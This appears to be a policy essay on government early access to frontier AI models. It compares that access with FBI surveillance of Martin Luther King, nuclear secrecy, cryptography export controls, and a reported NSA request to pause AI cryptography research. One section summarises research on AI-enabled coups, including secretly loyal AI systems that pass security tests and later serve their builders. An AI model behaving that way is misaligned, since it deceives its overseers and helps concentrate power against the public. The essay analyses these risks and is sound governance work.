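The best-known American example of an agency using surveillance to threaten someone is the FBI's surveillance of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr., which involved no advanced technology. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on King because the bureau suspected one of King's advisers of communist ties. The FBI then hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and recorded details of his private life.

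In November 1964, weeks before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI anonymously sent him a letter and a tape from those microphones. The letter threatened to expose him and told him there was only one thing left for him to do. King took this as a suggestion that he kill himself.

The threat failed, and King helped lead the Selma marches for voting rights the next spring. The FBI also offered damaging material to reporters, who did not publish it. Having secrets about someone doesn't guarantee control over them, although less famous people, with fewer allies, may be easier to frighten.

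The public learned about the letter from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that began in 1975. The committee found that King's case was part of a wider pattern:

- The FBI's headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.
- The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years and built an index of about 1.5 million names.
- The FBI had used anonymous letters to break up marriages and cost people their jobs.
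- Administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, had let agencies collect essentially political intelligence.

This record makes misuse of early access plausible, because officials began with a security concern and kept going when the material became useful for something else. It also makes today's lack of evidence less reassuring. The FBI's letter stayed secret for about 11 years, and Mythos is less than a year old. An abuse of this kind could happen now without the public knowing, though this is not evidence that it has happened.

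The comparison also has limits. The Church Committee's findings led to permanent intelligence committees in Congress and a special court for national security surveillance, which did not exist in 1964. The FBI also threatened King without a software flaw or exclusive technology. Early access would make such operations easier to carry out and extend to more people, but governments could attempt them without it.

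### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, consider a more extreme danger. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could do much of their work.

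The paper identifies three risk factors. The first is AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader and replace soldiers and civil servants who might have disobeyed. The second is secret loyalty, in which a system passes its security tests but later serves the person who built it. The third is exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

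Davidson and colleagues describe how exclusive access could arise. Only a few organisations build the most advanced models, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce their number. Once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading project may improve its models much faster than its rivals. Its executives, or government officials, could then restrict the best systems to themselves, citing security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of highly capable AI workers.

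That person could use the systems to develop new weapons without human staff who might raise the alarm, or to hack military robots the state already uses. A small part of the armed forces may be enough to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Exclusive access could also help a leader weaken a democracy gradually, through better propaganda and a systematic search for gaps in constitutional law.

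Release control is directly relevant to this third risk factor because it gives officials a lawful and respectable reason to have a model before others do. Blackmail also fits the paper's argument, although it isn't the main concern. Someone who can't replace a general or a judge with an AI system might still blackmail them into not interfering.

Current conditions are far from those the paper describes. Mythos is exceptional at finding software flaws, but it does not give its user a decisive lead in weapons or strategy, and open-weight models trail the best public ones in cyber ability by about half a year. Companies may have a larger lead over the public with the stronger models they keep in-house. A government that took exclusive control of those models would come closer to the paper's scenario than one that previewed a product for 30 days.

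### Would existing law prevent it?

Much of this surveillance and blackmail would already be illegal in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, federal law makes unauthorised wiretapping and hacking crimes, and blackmail is a crime whoever commits it. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that early access to a model gives officials no new right to read anyone's email.

The law still leaves room for abuse, because it gives foreigners abroad little protection and restricts collecting data more than analysing data the government already has. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collected foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI ran 57,094 searches of American data from that collection in 2023, according to The Cyber Post. An agency could use a language model to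 examine everything in such a collection instead of searching for one name at a time, and lawmakers did not write the rules with that in mind.

Oversight can still work. After heavy criticism from Congress, the number of such searches by the FBI fell by more than half in a year, from 119,383 in 2022. But overseers need to know that something is happening. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division when it sent the letter to King, told the Church Committee that he had never heard a colleague ask whether a plan was lawful or moral.

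### Is 30 days too short to matter?

An agency can benefit from 30 days of early access long after the period ends. A software flaw remains useful until the maker learns of it and users install a fix. In one set of zero-days available to the American government, flaws typically lasted seven years or more, according to a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND that Zetter cites. Many companies take weeks or months to install a fix after the maker publishes it, as Alspach (2026) notes in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Installing a fix also doesn't recover data that an intruder has already copied.

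The agency's lead over the public can also last longer than 30 days, because the executive order sets no deadline for public release and each new model starts another period of early access. The NSA's access to Mythos was never limited to a 30-day preview.

Still, the objection has become stronger since 2017. RAND studied flaws that people had found by hand. If software makers receive a similar model a month after the NSA, they may find many of the same flaws soon afterwards, so flaws that once stayed secret for years might stay secret for only weeks. How many they find depends on the software, since makers of popular browsers will look hard, but a small firm that sells records software to clinics may not look at all.

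### Is a company with sole access just as dangerous?

A developer always has its model before the government does. Anthropic's staff could have used Mythos to break into computers before anyone outside the company knew what it could do. Davidson and colleagues include company executives among the people who might misuse exclusive access.

Developers can learn of security flaws before the public does. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The NSA had already told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not reveal which algorithms were affected. Secrecy may be sensible while people replace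 the weak systems, but it means everyone else has to trust the few who know the details not to exploit them.

A government would be better placed than a company to use such knowledge for blackmail. An intelligence agency already has large stores of private communications, staff trained in covert operations and legal authority to break into foreign systems. Officials can also threaten someone with an investigation or a prosecution. A company that hacked a senator's email would be committing a crime, and the government would have strong reasons to prosecute it. However, a company has no equivalent of the congressional committees that oversee the intelligence agencies.

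Moving sole access from a company to an agency therefore replaces one danger with another, and probably increases the risk of blackmail. Involving both can help, because each may notice what the other does. The Anthropic engineers inside the NSA might see misuse that no other outsider would. But they are there to make the model work for the agency, and once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't monitor it from outside.

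## What does the history of nuclear materials show?

In 1946 the United States made almost all nuclear technology government property. No company could own the material for an atomic bomb, and a scientist's new idea about nuclear weapons was legally secret as soon as it existed. Congress loosened these rules in 1954, but governments still decide who may hold bomb material. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Officials also used their control over nuclear technology for purposes that had little to do with safety, such as hiding experiments on hospital patients.

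### The physicists' own secrecy

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before any government told them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee scientist at Columbia University, urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing results that could help Nazi Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed, but by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

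One of the withheld papers reported that graphite was excellent for controlling neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Their programme might have gone differently if they had read the American result.

This voluntary system had the same weakness as OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, because it relied on everyone with something to publish to cooperate. In 1940 a team at Berkeley published a paper that hinted at the use of plutonium in weapons, and Britain protested through its embassy. Withholding papers also revealed information, because a Soviet expert noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the subject had become secret.

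### Government ownership

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of nuclear technology. The AEC took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who already held such material lost title to it but received compensation. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export it.

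The act also created a category of information called restricted data. It covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. Information in this category was secret without anyone having to classify it, and lawyers later described it as "born secret" or "born classified". A person who gave it to a foreign country in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

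An early draft of the act would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Congress abandoned that distinction because it was too hard to draw, so the final act restricted nearly all of both. A regulator of AI would have similar trouble separating the knowledge that makes a model good at programming from the knowledge that makes it good at hacking.

Secrecy slowed the government's own work as well. During the war, officials told scientists only what their own tasks required. Szilard testified in 1945 that this had kept American researchers from realising in 1940 that they could make enough bomb material. He thought this delayed the bomb until after the invasion of Europe. His estimate can't be checked, but he also described scientists who broke the rules to share useful results, including some on a uranium enrichment method that the project then adopted.

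The act barred exchanging information with other countries even about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, was shut out. It built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

### A regulator that wanted the industry to grow

By 1953 American companies were complaining that they could not develop nuclear power without access to the technical data. Officials also feared that the Soviet Union would win what one member of the Atomic Energy Commission called a "nuclear power race". Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

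A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. Anderljung and colleagues considered a similar pair of licences for AI, one for development and one for deployment. The AEC could let construction begin while safety questions remained open, assuming it would settle them before the reactor started.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) traces what went wrong to the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, which gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker, who was the official historian of the commission's successor, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

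The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an unusually advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC granted the construction permit even though its panel of outside experts had concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site.

A more damaging case began in late 1970, when researchers tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. Steam pressure forced about 90% of the emergency water out through the simulated leak before it reached the core. A real core was 144 inches long and built differently, so the test didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC, which was under pressure to license plants faster, tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that supervised it. The results became public in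 1971. The hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

Walker notes that the AEC's safety staff also imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes. But by then many people no longer believed the agency. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the agency in two (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research and development.

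The NSA has a similar conflict of interest in AI, because it designates models for review and also wants to use them.

### Inspectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

National laws could not stop other countries from building bombs, so governments added international controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare how much material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it, install seals and cameras, and check whether any is missing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept these inspections. In return, they could use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North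 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### What the control achieved

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. No terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon.

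Control over materials is only part of the reason that few states have built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection instead. Other governments decided that a bomb would cost too much or lead their neighbours to build one. Controls also failed to stop determined states such as the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, three years after the Atomic Energy Act, with help from spies who had worked inside the American project.

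Still, the controls made a bomb slow to build even for someone who had the designs. The engineer A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with stolen plans for uranium centrifuges, and Pakistan needed roughly another decade before it could make a weapon. That gave other governments years to notice and respond, though they failed to stop Pakistan.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who needed access to restricted data. This was a sensible precaution against spies, but it also let officials exclude people whose advice they disliked.

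J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, advised in 1949 against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953. Its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his Communist associations before and during the war, most of which officials had known about for years.

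At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, the AEC's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to read. The FBI was also tapping his telephone and passing on what it learned about his discussions with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

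Officials' one serious argument was that Oppenheimer had admitted lying to wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known of that episode since the war, and the AEC had cleared him in 1947. His contract as an adviser was also due to expire the day after the commissioners' final vote, so they could have ended his access to secrets by not renewing it.

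Any secret review of AI models will depend on security clearances too. An expert who loses a clearance can still criticise the policy in public, but no longer knows the facts that officials use to defend it.

### Secrecy as protection from lawsuits

From 1945 to 1947, doctors working with the American bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The doctors did not expect the injections to benefit the patients, and the project kept no adequate record of consent.

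When the AEC took over in 1947, one of its officers refused to release a report on two of these patients, although an earlier official had seen no security objection to publishing it. The officer warned of a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction*. The main study of the injections became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

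This was a policy, not one official's decision. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 memo in which the AEC ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Publicly, the AEC said that secrecy was only for national security.

President Clinton set up the advisory committee in 1994, after the Cold War ended and reporters drew attention to the experiments. It found that the government sponsored thousands of human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, and deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) notes that most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer and were unlikely to have injured anyone. The committee thought the lasting distrust was probably more significant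 than the physical harm.

The committee's account of how the secrecy worked is especially relevant to AI. Officials kept some classification rules secret, so outsiders could not object when staff broke them. From 1951, presidential orders allowed classification only for national security, but the *ACHRE Report* found that officials kept withholding embarrassing material by informal means, such as telling researchers not to share unclassified information with the press. Information that was "born secret" also tended to stay secret, because nobody had to justify the secrecy.

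The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing AI models gives officials the same opportunity to hide mistakes, though there is no evidence that they have done so. If a government test caused an accident, or reviewers missed a dangerous ability, the officials responsible could decide whether to tell anyone.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American government tried to apply the born-secret rule to a journalist. Howard Morland had written an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government's theory was unusual because it did not require proof that anyone had classified or leaked the information. The government had to show only that the article met the legal definition of restricted data and that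 the magazine had the state of mind the law required.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb in March 1979, while acknowledging that courts treat such orders with great suspicion. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. A hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon, by his count 26 years after the first American test, and he wrote that even if others would eventually succeed, "time itself may be very important".

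He also compared the possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This argument is attractive whenever a possible harm is enormous, and supporters of AI release control make a similar one. But judges can use it to justify almost any restriction if they consider only how bad the harm would be and not how likely the publication is to cause it.

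The order failed within months. Scientists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing public sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. A newspaper then published another letter, which revealed the secret. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in November.

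There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The physical obstacles Warren described remained after the information became public. If someone leaks the weights of a dangerous model, however, the recipients get a working product and need only computers to use it.

### Fuel for Tarapur

American companies helped build India's nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply the station's fuel for 30 years, as ThePrint recounts. Some American officials saw such sales as a source of influence. Sarkar (2018) quotes the State Department's claim that leading the reactor market would give the United States "maximum control". If the United States did not sell reactors, another country might sell them on easier terms.

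India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that by 1976 the American government could no longer deny that India might have used American-supplied materials in the test. Congress responded with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which tightened the conditions for nuclear cooperation (Squassoni, 2008, *Looking Back*). To buy American fuel, countries without recognised nuclear weapons would have to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but refused them at its other sites.

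India asked for 19.8 tonnes of fuel in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. The United States held back both shipments while it pressed for wider inspections. An Indian editorial ran under the headline *US blackmail*. This was coercion rather than blackmail, because Washington had no secret to reveal. India had a real grievance, because the new condition came 15 years after the original promise.

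India did not give in. In May 1980 the American government announced that it planned to license the sales anyway. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), a State Department official said the United States wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. The Senate let the sale proceed that September by 48 votes to 46.

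India had some leverage of its own. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* explains that India claimed the right to extract plutonium from Tarapur's used fuel, a right the United States disputed. If the Americans stopped fuel deliveries, India could argue that they had broken the agreement and that it no longer had to respect their conditions.

France later took over as supplier but decided to stop in 1993. Some Indian officials saw this as another attempt to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China and then Russia supplied fuel next. In 2006 Congress allowed the president to waive several legal requirements for India, and in 2008 President Bush sent Congress the agreement described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India never opened all its facilities to inspection.

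Cleary's *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making* reviews American efforts in the 1970s involving Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about American influence is misplaced. The best evidence against this conclusion is South Korea, which cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976 under American pressure. But South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the United States could threaten far more than a loss of fuel.

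A hosted AI model is usually easier to replace than uranium, so the threat to cut it off is weaker. The exception is when the country also depends on the supplier for something it can't replace, as in South Korea.

### Why chips are a closer match than models

Nuclear controls work partly because of the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. AI models lack most of those properties, but the specialised chips that train and run them have several.

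| Property | Fissile material | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Requires a reactor or an enrichment plant | None once copies are public | Few factories can make them |
| Ease of copying | Every kilogram has to be produced | Anyone with the file can copy it | Every chip has to be manufactured |
| Detectability | Radioactive, and production leaves physical traces | A copy can sit unnoticed on a disk | Single chips are easy to hide, large data centres are not |
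| Civilian use | Mostly power and research, in forms that inspectors can check | Very wide, and the same file can serve an attacker | Very wide |
| Origin | A secret government project | Mainly private companies | Private companies |
| Suppliers | A few, under close state control | Several developers, plus anyone with a copy | A few designers and even fewer manufacturers |

The largest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and stealing that much leaves the store 8 kilograms short. A model with 3 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 3 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. At a billion bits per second, someone could copy it in under seven hours without removing the original.

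Training such a model is much harder to conceal. Suppose training takes 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training would then need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, so finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A government could plausibly find a site that size, and could count the chips delivered to it.

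Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen for one copy. Controlling chips can therefore limit who develops frontier models and who runs them on a huge scale, but it can't reliably stop a small group from using weights that are already public.

Chips are also harder to control than fissile material. Companies buy millions of them for ordinary business, and chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish peaceful from military material by measuring it. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. Inspectors couldn't make that distinction by measuring chips, because the same chips can train a hacking model or a translation model.

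Frontier AI would be harder for a government to take over than nuclear technology was in 1946. The U.S. government already owned the bomb project then, and there was no commercial nuclear power industry. Private companies developed today's frontier models and sell them to hundreds of millions of people. A government that copied the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have to compensate the owners, take away tools that people use every day, and classify research that scientists have been publishing for decades.

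### Writers for and against the comparison

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend much of the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and hostile states by tracking advanced chips, much as they track fissile material, and by protecting model weights from theft. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a more limited case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that governments can detect chips and deny people access to them, and that a few companies dominate the supply, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share.

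Governments can also borrow nuclear security methods without treating models like plutonium. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. They found that successful regimes had a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Their strictest option for AI includes in-person inspections and the power to suspend a company's operations. The nuclear comparison works well here because a company can guard a file on its own servers much as a plant operator guards a reactor, but these methods don't address weights that the company has decided to publish.

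Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a single type of weapon that depends on scarce materials. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

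The critics are persuasive about models that are already public, and the short lag between closed and open-weight models supports them. Their case is weaker for advanced chip factories, which are as hard to duplicate as a uranium enrichment plant. But tracking chips the way uranium is tracked would give the countries that control the supply the kind of leverage Washington tried to use over Tarapur, and their customers would have fewer alternative suppliers than India had.

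## What do the histories of cryptography and broadcast licensing show?

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is more like an AI model than plutonium is, because it is information that anyone can copy and banks need it as much as spies do. The American government tried to control it for more than 20 years and largely gave up in 2000, but in December 2026 the NSA was reportedly asking AI companies to pause their research on cryptography. Broadcasting shows another danger, because stations need a government licence and officials have used that need to influence what the stations' owners publish.

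### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Governments did most of the advanced work on cryptography until 1976, when two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Academic interest grew quickly, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. In 1978 it sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler. They faced up to two years in prison if they disobeyed. Both men went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn.

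The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida dissented from the recommendation. Some researchers took part in the scheme and others ignored it.

A professor could refuse an NSA request not to publish more easily than a company with government contracts could. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

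### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave officials more power, because the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and sending it abroad required the kind of licence that a weapon did. In the early 1990s, companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to find a 40-bit key used by the Netscape browser, which took eight days. Netscape's American customers could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values and would take trillions of trillions of years to search at the same speed.

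The rules also led to absurd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the code for several ciphers but not a disk with the same code. The rules did lasting damage to American users too. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade keys, which their software still supported.

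In 1993, the Clinton administration tried a compromise called the Clipper chip. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Using the chip was voluntary, and the government planned to create a market by buying telephones that contained it.

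Few others wanted a telephone whose key the government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a flaw in the chip's design. The chip attached a block of data to each call so that police could identify the right key, but it checked that block with only a 16-bit number. There are 65,536 such numbers, so a user needed less than an hour to find a fake block that passed the check, and could then make strongly encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

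In 1996 the administration used export permission as leverage for a similar goal. Companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products that gave the authorities a way to recover keys. Their permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on their progress. Officials were now using the licence to change what companies would build next, including for customers at home, as well as to judge whether a product was safe to export.

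### Bernstein and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The panel held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, since cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the rules lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires, because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security or foreign policy required it, parts of the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to court.

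The ruling is weaker support for AI developers than it sounds. Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, but the judges did not decide whether object code was speech. The full appeals court also withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, and no final ruling settled the question.

The new rules of January 2000 let companies export ordinary encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single government review. They also let programmers post free source code online if they notified the government. By then American companies were complaining that export controls lost them sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. A 1999 study at George Washington University had counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

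Control probably did slow the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, which would have helped the NSA to read foreign messages. But the government could not keep up a restriction that hurt its own industry and that foreigners could easily avoid. Only some of the reasons apply to AI:

| Why control failed | Encryption in the 1990s | Hosted frontier model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of making it | One programmer could write a good product | Training may need tens of thousands of chips | Expensive to train, but nobody has to repeat the work |
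| Easy copying | Anyone could copy a program | Customers receive answers, not the model | Anyone can copy the file |
| Foreign substitutes | Hundreds of products | Open models catch up on cyber ability within months | Other open models exist |
| Demand from ordinary business | Banks and online shops needed it | Very wide | Very wide |
| Protection as speech | Two appeals judges accepted it for source code | Undecided | Undecided, and probably weaker than for source code |

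A hosted model is therefore much easier to control than encryption was. Foreign competition is the main weakness both kinds of control share. American officials took most of a decade to accept that foreign encryption had made their rules pointless, but an order against an AI model may lose most of its value in six months.

The encryption debate is also relevant to the secrecy of the current American framework. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, reviewed the country's policy on cryptography. Most of its members received security clearances and saw classified material, and they still concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without it.

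### The request of December 2026

Until recently, AI companies treated cryptography much as academics do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

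Later findings did affect cryptography that people currently rely on. On 2 December, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in it. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

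Reports soon followed that the agency had also asked the companies to stop looking. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's research nearly stopped in November. Anthropic still published new results on another branch of cryptography on 30 November, so any pause did not cover all of its cryptography research.

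In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended testing models for the ability to develop such attacks because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

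The NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), but did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency could make such a request and still sincerely believe that it was not slowing AI as a whole.

#### From publication to research

The reported request goes further than the voluntary review of the 1980s, which covered what researchers published, because a pause would restrict what they may try to discover. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out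 that the agency's legal authority for such restrictions is unclear.

Giving the NSA a first look at frontier models would add to the conflict between its spying and its defensive work. The agency's public warning about a weakness is evidence that it takes defence seriously, because an agency that cared only about spying would have had reason to keep quiet. But it might not disclose the next weakness as quickly.

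Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, since people may need time to replace a weak system before attackers learn about it. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, any weakness remains, and someone in another country may find it first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many specialists without that interest share her view. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that independent experts as well as large companies thought the controls would harm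 national security.

The argument is strongest when replacements exist and people can install them. It is weaker when a discovery would break something that nobody can replace for years, because each additional person who knows adds risk but little protection. A short pause while operators replace the affected systems is easier to defend than a permanent rule about who may do the mathematics.

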